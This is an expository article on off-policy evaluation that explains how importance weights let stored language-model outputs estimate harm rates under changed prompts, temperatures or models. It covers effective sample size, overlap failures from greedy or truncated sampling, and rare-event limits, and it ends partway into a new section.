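# Reusing stored model outputs to estimate behaviour under changed conditions

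## What is being estimated, and why anyone would reuse old outputs

Off-policy evaluation is a branch of statistics and machine learning that uses records of a system's behaviour under one set of conditions to estimate how it would behave under another. A "policy" is any rule for choosing an action, such as how a doctor prescribes drugs, an advertising engine picks adverts or a language model picks words. Statisticians and engineers developed most of the methods for surveys, medicine and recommendation systems. Researchers now apply them to large language models, whose developers have huge numbers of old conversations and want to know how often a changed model would do something harmful.

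A cache is a store of a model's past outputs, the prompts and settings that produced them, and any judgments of them that people or programs have recorded. The logged condition is the model, prompt and settings that the cache came from. The target condition is the changed model, prompt or settings that the evaluator wants to know about. Instead of using the cache, the evaluator can usually sample afresh, which means running the target condition and counting how often the behaviour occurs in the new outputs.

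### The harm rate

A language model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over all possible answers y, and each run draws one sample from it.

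A judge then decides whether the answer meets a stated definition of harmful behaviour. The judge can be a person, a classifier or a second language model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a cruder test in part of their work on dangerous chemistry, checking whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in the answer. Two judges can produce quite different harm rates for the same answers, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

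For a single prompt, the harm rate is the probability that an answer drawn from p(y | x) meets the definition. For a population of prompts it is the average of those probabilities, with each prompt counting as often as it occurs. Write D(x) for the probability of prompt x, and h(x, y) for the judgment, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. The quantity is then

H = Σ D(x) · p(y | x) · h(x, y),

where the sum runs over all prompts and all answers.

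Stating the prompt distribution D is as necessary as stating h, because a rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 means something different on a benchmark of bomb-making questions than on a day of ordinary traffic. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, regard choosing a workable distribution over prompts as a key difficulty. They construct an artificial one using a surrogate model, so that their probabilities at least refer to a distribution other people can sample from again.

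One answer per prompt reveals very little about p. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five open models. For each request, they took one greedy answer (the software always picks the most probable token) and then 10,000 random ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but for 74.0% of them at least one of the 10,000 random answers was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are shares of requests, not harm rates, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to count a request. They show that a single greedy answer can miss harmful answers the model sometimes gives. Even a rate of one harmful answer per million queries means one a day on average for a service that handles a million queries a day.

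### How precise fresh sampling is

Draw n prompts independently from D, generate one answer to each, and judge them all. The fraction of harmful answers estimates H with a standard error of

√(H(1 − H)/n),

the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for yes-or-no scores. For common behaviour this is comfortable. At a harm rate of 10%, a thousand answers pin the rate down to within about two percentage points either way.

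If the rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, a sample of ten thousand answers is too small to estimate it well. The sample contains one harmful answer on average, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers. An evaluator who sees none can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about a million answers. The number needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so a rate of 1 in a billion would take a hundred billion answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion as an example of the range that needs measuring, and calls naive sampling at those rates computationally infeasible.

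It is tempting to get the numbers up by drawing many answers to the same few prompts. Miller's analysis shows how little this can buy. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the harm rate between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's worked example, where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds. Treating related items as independent can also make an estimate seem far more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for shared passages.

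A cache often looks huge, but a million stored answers to 300 prompts are very good evidence about those 300 prompts and rather thin evidence about the traffic the prompts came from. The problem is worse for harmful behaviour, because Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to elicit it, and a small set of prompts can miss those queries entirely.

### What can change between the logged and the target condition

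The formula for H has three factors, and the use of a cache depends on which of them the change alters.

| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or wording of the request | The answers' probabilities |
| Temperature or another sampling setting | The answers' probabilities |
| Model weights (a new version, further training) | The answers' probabilities |
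| Rule for choosing among several answers | The probabilities of the answer the user receives; the model's own stay as they were |
| Definition of harm | Only the judgment |
| Mix of prompts | The prompts' probabilities |
| Users or tools in a conversation | The probabilities of every prompt after the first turn |

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain why the sorting matters. They wanted to know how Bing's advertising system would have performed with a different scoring model. For each page the system serves, they wrote the probability of everything that happens as a product of factors (the query, the eligible adverts, the bids, the scores, the clicks and so on), then replaced only the scores factor. Dividing the new probability by the old cancels all the other factors. The resulting ratio is the importance weight, and computing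 it requires knowing only the factors that differ.

The same cancellation applies here. If only the system prompt changes, D cancels, and the evaluator needs the probability of each stored answer under the old and new system prompts. If only the mix of prompts changes, p cancels, and the evaluator doesn't need to run a model.

If only the definition of harm changes, the old answers don't need to be reweighted. They are still a fair sample of what the model produces, so the evaluator scores them with the new judge and averages the results. Bottou and colleagues call this replaying. It works whenever the evaluator knows every step between the change and the measurement, and here the judge is the only step. If the judge is a human expert, the expense is in the judging.

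When the system prompt is reworded, the evaluator can treat it as part of the condition and let x be the user's message alone, so that every stored answer has a probability under both conditions. If the system prompt is instead counted as part of x, the two conditions have no prompt in common and the cache looks useless. The evaluator can't assume that a small edit has a small effect. Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no adversarial intent can shift a query's harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

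Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. An evaluator who lowers it to get steadier results also changes what is being measured. Miller imagines a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. The model gets two thirds of them right on average at temperature 1, but three quarters at temperature 0, where it always gives its likelier answer.

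Conversations mix two of the factors because a user's second message responds to the first answer. A changed model will therefore receive different second messages even if the users stay the same. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* avoids this problem by holding the conversation so far fixed and regenerating only the next answer.

The mix of prompts can also shift without anyone intending it. Bottou and colleagues retell a medical case in which one treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The gentler treatment did better overall because doctors had been giving it to the easier cases. Comparing models from chat logs can go wrong in the same way when users choose their model, since they may well take different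 requests to different models. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses this situation and notes that the standard methods assume no hidden cause links the choice of action to its outcome in the logs.

### When reuse is worth the trouble

The reason for reusing old records is obvious in medicine, because a patient who received one treatment cannot go back and receive the other. An evaluator who has the target language model, however, can usually run it as many times as the budget allows. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) notes that classical off-policy evaluation assumes the new policy cannot be run, whereas with language models the text is cheap to generate and expert grading is expensive.

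Their benchmark suggests that fresh sampling should be the default, although it measured general answer quality rather than harm and used GPT-5 in place of an expert. On 4,961 prompts and five model configurations, they generated new answers and scored them with a cheap judge calibrated against a small set of better labels. This ranked pairs of configurations correctly 94% of the time on average. A standard weighting method that used only logged answers was right 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

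One remaining reason to reuse stored outputs is that they may already have expert labels. A specialist's verdict applies only to the text it was given for, so new outputs need new verdicts. If each verdict takes a toxicologist an hour and no inexpensive judge is nearly as accurate, a few thousand old verdicts are worth some statistical effort to keep in use.

A model's retirement is a weaker reason to reuse its old outputs than it seems, because reusing them also requires running the model. Someone who wants to know how a withdrawn model would have behaved under stricter instructions can't generate new answers and has only the cached ones. Weighting those requires the probability of each one under the stricter instructions, which has to be computed with the model itself. Unless someone kept a copy, it may be impossible to estimate the behaviour.

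With private traffic, the prompts are the scarce part. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, the developer takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's answer, generates a new one with the candidate model and counts the undesired behaviour. In the formula, D comes from the log and p is sampled anew. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and each prediction can be checked against real traffic after release. Outsiders have no such conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether public ones can be used instead.

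Testing agents, which act through tools instead of only writing text, poses some of the same difficulty as testing in medicine, because a trial run can cost money or break things. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) aims to estimate a new agent's performance without running it in the real environment. It describes a plain average over old runs as severely biased, and it trains a simulator instead of computing weights for those runs.

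The remaining case is rare events, which take so many samples to observe that generating them is expensive even when each one is cheap. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment because of the number of uses. An ordinary cache doesn't help when the harm is as rare under the logged condition as under the target. If the rate is one in 10,000, then 10,000 stored answers contain about one example, the same as 10,000 new ones. The cache has to come from a model that shows the behaviour more often, and Angell and colleagues deliberately build such a model.

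### From surveys to server logs

The idea of weighting observations to stand for a different population comes from survey sampling. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) traces it to Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943 and Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. Suppose a statistical office surveys every large firm but only one small firm in fifty. It can estimate total employment without bias if it counts each small firm in the sample fifty times. In general, each unit gets a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being in the sample. The office must know that chance, and the chance must be greater than zero. Both conditions also apply when reusing language model outputs, where the second is called overlap.

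Web companies took up the problem around 2010. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) worked on the front page of Yahoo!, where testing a new recommender live took a lot of engineering and could annoy readers. The logs recorded clicks only for the article each reader had seen. Their method, which also appears in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), uses logs from a system that picked articles uniformly at random. They ran the new algorithm through the log, kept the visits where its choice matched the logged one, and discarded the rest. With K articles to choose from, they kept one visit in K on average, so they needed about K times T logged visits to get T usable ones.

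Relying on matching outputs is tolerable with twenty articles but impractical with text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of a hundred tokens, and two models will almost never produce the same one. Horvitz–Thompson weights and models that predict the outcome of each action were already the two common ways to evaluate a policy from logged decisions. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) combined them, using advertising and health care as examples. At Bing, where a controlled experiment typically took a couple of months, Bottou and colleagues used weights to get answers from data they already had.

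This approach has only recently been applied to language models. *OTROPE* (2026) argues for evaluating them from historical prompts, responses and feedback, but notes that the logs typically come from older models and that long responses make the probability ratios unstable. Language models are easier in one respect, because anyone who can run both the old model and the new one can compute the probability each assigns to a stored answer without generating new text. Dudík and colleagues had to allow for logs whose past policy was unknown, so they had to estimate the probability of each logged action.

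## How importance weights turn old outputs into a new estimate

Suppose an evaluator knows how probable each stored answer was under the logged condition and how probable it would be under the target condition. The evaluator can then correct for the difference by counting some answers more than once and others less than once. Write q(y | x) for the logged probability of answer y to prompt x, and keep p(y | x) for the target probability. The importance weight is

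w(x, y) = p(y | x) / q(y | x).

Each copy of an answer in the cache counts as five if the answer is five times as likely under the target condition as under the original one, and as one fifth if it is a fifth as likely.

### Why the weighted average works

The target harm rate is the sum over all prompts and answers of D(x) · p(y | x) · h(x, y). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged:

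H = Σ D(x) · q(y | x) · [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · h(x, y).

The first two factors are the probability that a random entry in the cache is this prompt with this answer. The sum is therefore the average of weight times judgment over the outputs of the logged condition. With n cached outputs, the estimate is

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · hᵢ.

Angell and colleagues derive the same identity for a single query and note that the estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many caches. Dividing by q is valid only if the logged condition could have produced every harmful answer the target condition can produce. If all the weights equal 1, Ĥ is the fraction of cached answers that are harmful.

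The verdicts hᵢ are the old ones, so the evaluator needs no new answers or judging. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, calls this a "what-if simulation", in which one draws a sample once under one setting and reuses its values for every other setting of interest. Feng and Staum (2017), in *Green Simulation*, studied the same idea for firms that run one simulation repeatedly with different inputs. In examples on catastrophe bonds and credit risk, reusing the earlier runs reduced the mean squared error by more than a factor of ten.

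### The weight of a whole text

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product too. As Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, write it, the weight of an answer of T tokens is

w = Π p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T.

The evaluator gets these probabilities by rescoring, also called teacher forcing, which means running the model over the finished text instead of letting it generate. In a single pass, the model computes next-token probabilities at every position, and the evaluator looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the text. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) uses rescoring to detect plagiarism. It has a model score a passage with and without the suspected source in its context, then compares the scores to measure how much the source helps predict the passage.

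The evaluator works with logarithms because a 300-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, which is too small for the number formats that models usually run in. To get the weight, the evaluator adds up the token log probabilities under each condition, subtracts the total for the logged condition from the total for the target condition, and exponentiates the difference.

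Small differences per token compound quickly when multiplied together. If every token of a 300-token answer is 1% likelier under the target condition, the answer's weight is about 20. If every token is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.05. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same exponential growth with length in reinforcement learning, where developers train a language model on answers from slightly older versions of itself. GRPO, a common training method, avoids this growth by weighting each token by its own ratio alone and ignoring the ratios of earlier tokens. This keeps the variance low but biases the result, so an estimate based on a judge's reading of whole answers needs the full product.

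The evaluator can leave out the later tokens' ratios when the verdict is settled early. In a keyword test like the one Jones and colleagues used, an answer counts as harmful once the keyword appears. Nothing the model writes afterwards can change the verdict, and the later ratios multiply to 1 on average, so stopping the multiplication at the keyword introduces no bias. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proves that stopping early in this way lowers the variance of the ratio whenever the later ratios vary at all.

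### How each change enters the ratio

Any probability that is the same under both conditions cancels out of the importance weight, as in the Bing example. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) shows that, for a model acting in an environment, the probabilities of the starting prompt and of the environment's responses cancel, leaving only the ratios of the model's token probabilities. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to know how common a prompt is in real traffic, as long as the cached prompts are a fair sample of that traffic.

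If only the system prompt changes, the same model scores the same tokens of each stored answer twice, once after the old system prompt and once after the new one. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this in a training method. A frozen model scores one response under an instruction to think lightly and again under an instruction to think heavily, and the difference in each token's log probability shows which instruction the token fits better. An evaluator would replace those instructions with the old and new system prompts and sum the differences over the answer's tokens.

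Temperature is slightly harder. At temperature γ, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/γ and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) gives the probability of a whole text as

p_γ(y) = Π [ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)^(1/γ) / Σᵥ p(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)^(1/γ) ],

where the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. That sum depends on the text so far, so it differs from answer to answer and doesn't cancel. *Power-SMC* (2026) makes the same point when it explains why lowering the temperature is not the same as raising the whole text's probability to a power.

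For example, suppose two stored answers have two tokens each, and every chosen token had probability 0.5 at temperature 1. Each answer then has probability 0.25. The two first tokens were the only options at the first step. At the second step, the first answer's token had one alternative, also at 0.5, while the second answer's token had five alternatives at 0.1 each. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 leaves the first answer's probability at 0.25, because equally likely tokens stay equally likely, so its weight is 1. The probability of the second answer's second token rises from 0.5 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 5 × 0.01) = 0.83, which gives that answer a weight of 1.67. The evaluator can't calculate these different weights from the chosen tokens' probabilities alone, because they are the same for both answers. The evaluator also needs the probabilities of the alternatives, and has to rescore the text if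 nobody saved them.

One pass is enough for any number of temperatures, since each is a recalculation from the same token probabilities. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) scores stored answers at a set of "virtual temperatures" in this way, and proves that each answer's likelihood rises to a single peak as temperature increases, then falls. It averages the log probability over an answer's tokens so that long and short answers are comparable. An importance weight must be calculated from the total log probability. In the 300-token example above, averaging would turn a weight of 20 into 1.01.

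Reusing outputs for a new model version requires running them through both the old and new versions, and the weights may be much less even. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using answers from a version up to ten updates old. The weights became so uneven that a few answers dominated each update, and then training reward and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply. This shows that a difference of even a few updates can be a problem, although the run was becoming unstable in any case and so isn't evidence of how far apart two finished releases would be.

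### A worked example

Suppose a cache holds 1,000 answers to the same prompt, and each is a refusal, a partial answer that gives some help but nothing dangerous, or a harmful answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all answers of one kind have the same weight and that the cache contains exactly the expected number of each kind.

| Kind of answer | Logged probability | Target probability | Weight | Number in cache | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
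|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 900 | 800 | 711 |
| Partial | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 90 | 150 | 250 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,211 |

Only the harmful answers have h = 1, so the estimate is 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05, which is the target harm rate.

The weights add up to 1,000, the number of answers. The average weight under the logged condition is always 1 if that condition covers everything the target can produce, because averaging p/q over q gives the sum of p, which is 1. In a real cache the total will vary around n, and a total far from n suggests that something is wrong or that a few rare answers account for much of the total.

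### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, and statisticians usually summarise the loss as an effective sample size. Owen's slides give the reasoning. Take n independent measurements, each with variance σ², and average them using fixed weights. The variance of the weighted average is σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of m measurements has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

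m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

and this m is the effective sample size. It equals n when all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 when a single answer has nearly all the weight. In the example it is 1,000² / 1,211, or about 826.

That suggests the cache is nearly as good as 826 fresh answers. For the harm rate it is far worse. Owen's variance formula, applied to a yes-or-no verdict, says that one weighted verdict has a variance of

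(average of w² · h under the logged condition) − H² = 0.01 × 25 − 0.0025 = 0.2475.

A fresh answer from the target condition has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about a fifth of the 0.2475 for a weighted cached answer. The 1,000 cached answers therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 1,000 × 0.0475 / 0.2475 ≈ 190 fresh answers.

Counting the harmful answers gives almost the same figure without the formula. The cache has ten, as many as a fresh sample of 200 answers would contain at a harm rate of 5%. If the cache had happened to contain seven, the estimate would have been 3.5%, and with thirteen, 6.5%.

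The effective sample size does not reflect this because its formula uses the weights but not the judgments. The formula treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to what the evaluator is measuring, an assumption Owen flags with a question mark. Here the harmful answers are exactly the ones with the large weights. If the evaluator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, 826 would be about right for a property unrelated to the kind of answer, such as whether the text has an even number of words.

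*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the usual formula for effective sample size to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong. Deriving it from the exact definition takes several approximations, one of which removes the quantity being estimated. Kong and his co-authors admitted in 1994 that the discarded term was not guaranteed to be small. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also warns that the error may be substantial, but defends the formula as a general measure for people who want to estimate many different things from one sample. That defence is fair, and an evaluator can compute the formula before collecting any verdicts, but it shouldn't be the only check on an estimate of harm.

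Elvira and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which the logged and target conditions are identical. Every weight is then 1, so the effective sample size equals the number of outputs, n, however rare the event. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, a sample of 1,000 answers has an effective sample size of 1,000 but most likely contains no harmful answers.

They suggest multiplying each weight by the measured quantity before applying the formula. With yes-or-no verdicts, this means using only the weights of the harmful answers, which gives 10 in the example. This count is a better guide here because it shows how many harmful answers the estimate depends on, and it falls when their weights are uneven. If one of the ten had a weight of 41 and the other nine had a weight of 1, the estimate would still be 5%, but the count would fall to about 1.5. By the variance formula,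 the whole cache would then give an estimate only as precise as one from 28 fresh answers.

### Why it matters which condition was riskier

If the cache instead comes from the riskier condition and the evaluator wants the harm rate of the safer one, the weights become 1.125 for refusals, 0.6 for partial answers and 0.2 for harmful ones.

| | Safer cache, riskier target | Riskier cache, safer target |
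|---|---|---|
| Logged harm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Target harm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful answers in the cache | 10 | 50 |
| Weight of each | 5 | 0.2 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 1.57 points | 0.14 points |
| Standard error with 1,000 fresh answers | 0.69 points | 0.31 points |
| Effective sample size | 826 | 936 |
| Worth in fresh answers | about 190 | about 5,200 |

The 1,000 stored answers are now as useful as about 5,000 new ones, because a fresh sample with a harm rate of 1% would need to be about that large to contain the fifty harmful answers already in the cache. The usual effective sample size rises only from 826 to 936, and by definition it can't exceed the 1,000 answers stored.

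When all harmful answers have the same weight, the variance formula reduces to a simple rule. The cache is worth

n × (odds of harm under the logged condition) / (odds of harm under the target condition)

fresh answers, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Reuse therefore favours estimating a safer condition from a riskier one, and loses precision in the other direction.

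This is awkward for safety work, because evaluators worry most about changes that make a model more dangerous. Suppose a model does harm once in 10,000 answers and a new system prompt raises the rate to one in 100. Ten thousand cached answers would contain one harmful answer on average, and they would estimate the new rate about as precisely as 99 fresh answers. If the evaluator can run the new condition, generating a few hundred new answers is better. The cache is much more useful for checking whether a fix worked, because the old answers then come from the condition with more harm.

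Owen's slides include a case with a much larger gain. Owen wanted the probability that a ten-task software project, planned to take 15 days, would take more than 70. Ordinary simulation produced such a delay twice in 10,000 runs. Owen first made every task take four times as long on average and weighted the runs to correct for the change. The effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and one run had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, and made 200,000 runs. This gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, with a variance about 1,200 times lower than ordinary simulation would give. The effective sample size was only 7,470, so someone relying on that number alone would have thought most of the value of the 200,000 runs had been lost.

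Owen's first attempt also shows that a riskier condition is not always a good source. A good source makes the target's own harmful answers more likely, and by similar factors. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) sets this as the aim when choosing a model to sample from, and warns that estimates can collapse if that model gives too little probability to some of those answers, even when it produces more harm overall.

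A change to the three-answer example shows how this happens. The logged harm rate is still 5% and the target rate is still 1%, but the harmful answers now either explain how to commit fraud or contain malware. Under the target condition, 0.8% of answers explain fraud and 0.2% contain malware. Under the logged condition, 4.99% explain fraud and only 0.01% contain malware. A fraud answer therefore has a weight of 0.16 and a malware answer has a weight of 20. The cache now gives an estimate about as precise as 240 fresh answers would, instead of 5,200. About nine times in ten, a cache of 1,000 will contain no malware answers. The estimate will then be near 0.8%, missing a fifth of the harm, while the effective sample size stays above 900.

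## Overlap: what the old condition could not have produced

Weights can only scale answers already in the cache, so no choice of weights could have supplied the missing malware answers. Overlap is meant to prevent this by requiring that the logged condition could have produced any answer the target condition can, and often enough for the cache to contain it. The term covers requirements of quite different strength, and a cache can meet one while failing another.

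### Strict, practical and event-specific overlap

Strict overlap requires only that q(y | x) be above zero whenever p(y | x) is. The reverse isn't required, because an answer that only the logged condition could give gets a weight of zero. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) calls this condition full support and shows that when it fails, the error is the expected outcome on the unsupported actions. For a harm rate, the estimate is on average too low by the target's probability of giving a harmful answer that the logged condition could never give.

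*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) points out that many real systems break this requirement, especially when they choose among many actions. Any two language models that share a vocabulary and sample from their full distributions have strict overlap, because the last step of their computation gives every token a probability above zero. This is a weak guarantee, since it holds even between a model trained to refuse everything and a model trained to refuse nothing.

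Practical overlap also takes the size of the cache into account. If the logged condition gives a harmful answer with probability q_A, a cache of n answers contains n · q_A of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − q_A)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n · q_A).

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use this to show that the estimate converges to the true rate only if n · q_A keeps growing. A cache expected to contain three harmful answers still contains none about 5% of the time. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about a hundred harmful answers, if they all have the same weight.

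Event-specific overlap is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the harmful outputs. Beh and colleagues require the logged probability to be above zero only for answers that count as the event and that the target could give. A cache from a system that never writes poetry can still be used to estimate how often another system explains bomb-making. This is enough for the plain weighted average. An evaluator who divides by the sum of the weights also needs the harmless answers covered, because that sum stands in for the target's total probability across all answers.

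Overlap is usually worst among the harmful outputs. Two conditions can produce very similar answers 99.9% of the time and completely different ones in the remaining 0.1%.

### Greedy decoding, top-p and near-certain refusal

A greedy cache fails the strict test against almost any target, because each prompt has one answer with a logged probability of 1 and every other text has probability zero. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats this case as harder than ordinary missing support, where the old system varied its choices. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives a toy example with three items to rank, in which the log only ever shows one of the six possible orders and the other five have no support.

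With text, the old condition could have produced almost none of the outputs that are possible under the new one. By Angell and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B, using stored greedy outputs to estimate the harm rate of ordinary sampling would give exactly zero for at least 72.4% of the requests for which random sampling produced harmful answers or a comparison was possible. Another 10,000 greedy runs would not change that estimate, because they would return the same answers.

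Swapping the two conditions restores strict overlap but doesn't help much. If the cache comes from ordinary sampling and the target is greedy, only the greedy answer gets nonzero weight, and that weight is one over its logged probability. For a 300-token answer whose tokens each had probability 0.9, that probability is about 2 in 100 trillion. The cache won't contain that answer, which a single run of the greedy model would produce.

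Most deployed systems use something between these two extremes. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common versions. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95. The software draws only from the tokens it kept, so it cannot produce any of the others at that step.

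Angell and colleagues print two answers from Llama-3.1-8B to a request for help making a fake ID. The refusal opens with "I can't" and the harmful answer with "I can provide", so they first differ at the second word. Suppose each word is one token and the model gives "can't" a probability of 97% after "I". If the logged condition used top-p sampling at 0.95, "can't" was the only word it could sample there, so it could not have produced the harmful answer.

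The weights may look normal even when the new condition can produce texts that the old one could not. Suppose the model stays the same but sampling changes from top-p to full, and truncation removed 2% of the probability at each of 100 steps. Under full sampling, a whole answer stays within the previously permitted tokens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The other 87% of the probability is on texts the cache could never have contained. Yet every cached answer has the same weight, 0.13, so the effective sample size equals the full size of the cache. Only the average weight shows the problem. It equals the share of the target's probability that the old condition could reach, which should be 1 but here is 0.13. If an evaluator forgets about the truncation and computes both probabilities from the full model, every weight will be exactly 1 and the average will not show the problem either.

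It is easy to forget that outputs were truncated, because default settings often apply truncation. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports a survey of training software, technical reports and public recipes for reinforcement learning. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampler, seven trained with an uncorrected mismatch between the sampler and the model. In the paper's experiments with truncated samples, correcting with importance ratios left 98% of the resulting drift in the model's entropy (how varied its output is) after one update. This result is about training, but the same limitation applies to reusing stored outputs, because importance ratios can't reweight tokens that were never sampled.

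*Stale but Stable* (2026) gives two remedies. The first is to apply the old truncation to the target as well, which restores overlap by changing the question to how a truncated target would behave. The second is to switch truncation off when collecting the outputs. For a cache, the second is clearly better if there is still time to do it. Answers from the full distribution can be reused later for any truncated target, because the ones that target couldn't produce drop out. In the example above, about 1,300 of 10,000 answers would remain.

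A model that almost always refuses passes the strict test for overlap but fails the practical one. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each request from Phi-4 and found no harmful answer to 72.9% of the requests. For those requests, reusing the stored answers would give an estimated harm rate of zero for any target, even one that always complied.

### One in a million against one in a hundred

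Suppose the logged condition produces one harmful answer in a million, the target condition produces one in a hundred, and the cache holds 10,000 answers. Any harmful answer in the cache has a weight of 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000. If all the harmless answers share the same weight, that weight is about 0.99.

| Harmful answers in the cache | Chance | Estimated harm rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
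| 0 | 99.0% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 200% | 4.5 |

The estimate averages 1% over many caches, so it is unbiased, as expected in theory. But no single cache gives an estimate close to 1%, and an evaluator, who has only one cache, will almost certainly conclude that the new condition is harmless.

As in the malware example, the effective sample size does not reveal the problem, and it is highest here exactly when the estimate is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) construct a starker case in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The logged condition picks evenly among N outputs, and the target puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them. Until that output appears, all the weights are exactly one half. With a million outputs and a sample of 10,000, the evaluator has a 99% chance of seeing only these equal weights and missing half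 of the target's behaviour.

In principle, the average weight does better. In the table's first row it is 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the harm that the cache lacks. But to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from noise with 10,000 answers, the evaluator needs the standard deviation of the weights to be below about 0.5. Weights rarely vary so little when answers are a few hundred tokens long.

By the odds rule for equal weights, these 10,000 cached answers are worth about one fresh answer. Ten thousand fresh answers would contain a hundred harmful ones and estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value. Beh and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the event's logged probability, q_A, is negligible next to its target probability, p_A, there are sample sizes at which fresh sampling works and weighting fails. Their proof uses n = 1/√(p_A · q_A), which is exactly 10,000 when p_A is one in a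 hundred and q_A is one in a million.

### How far a rewording can move the harm rate

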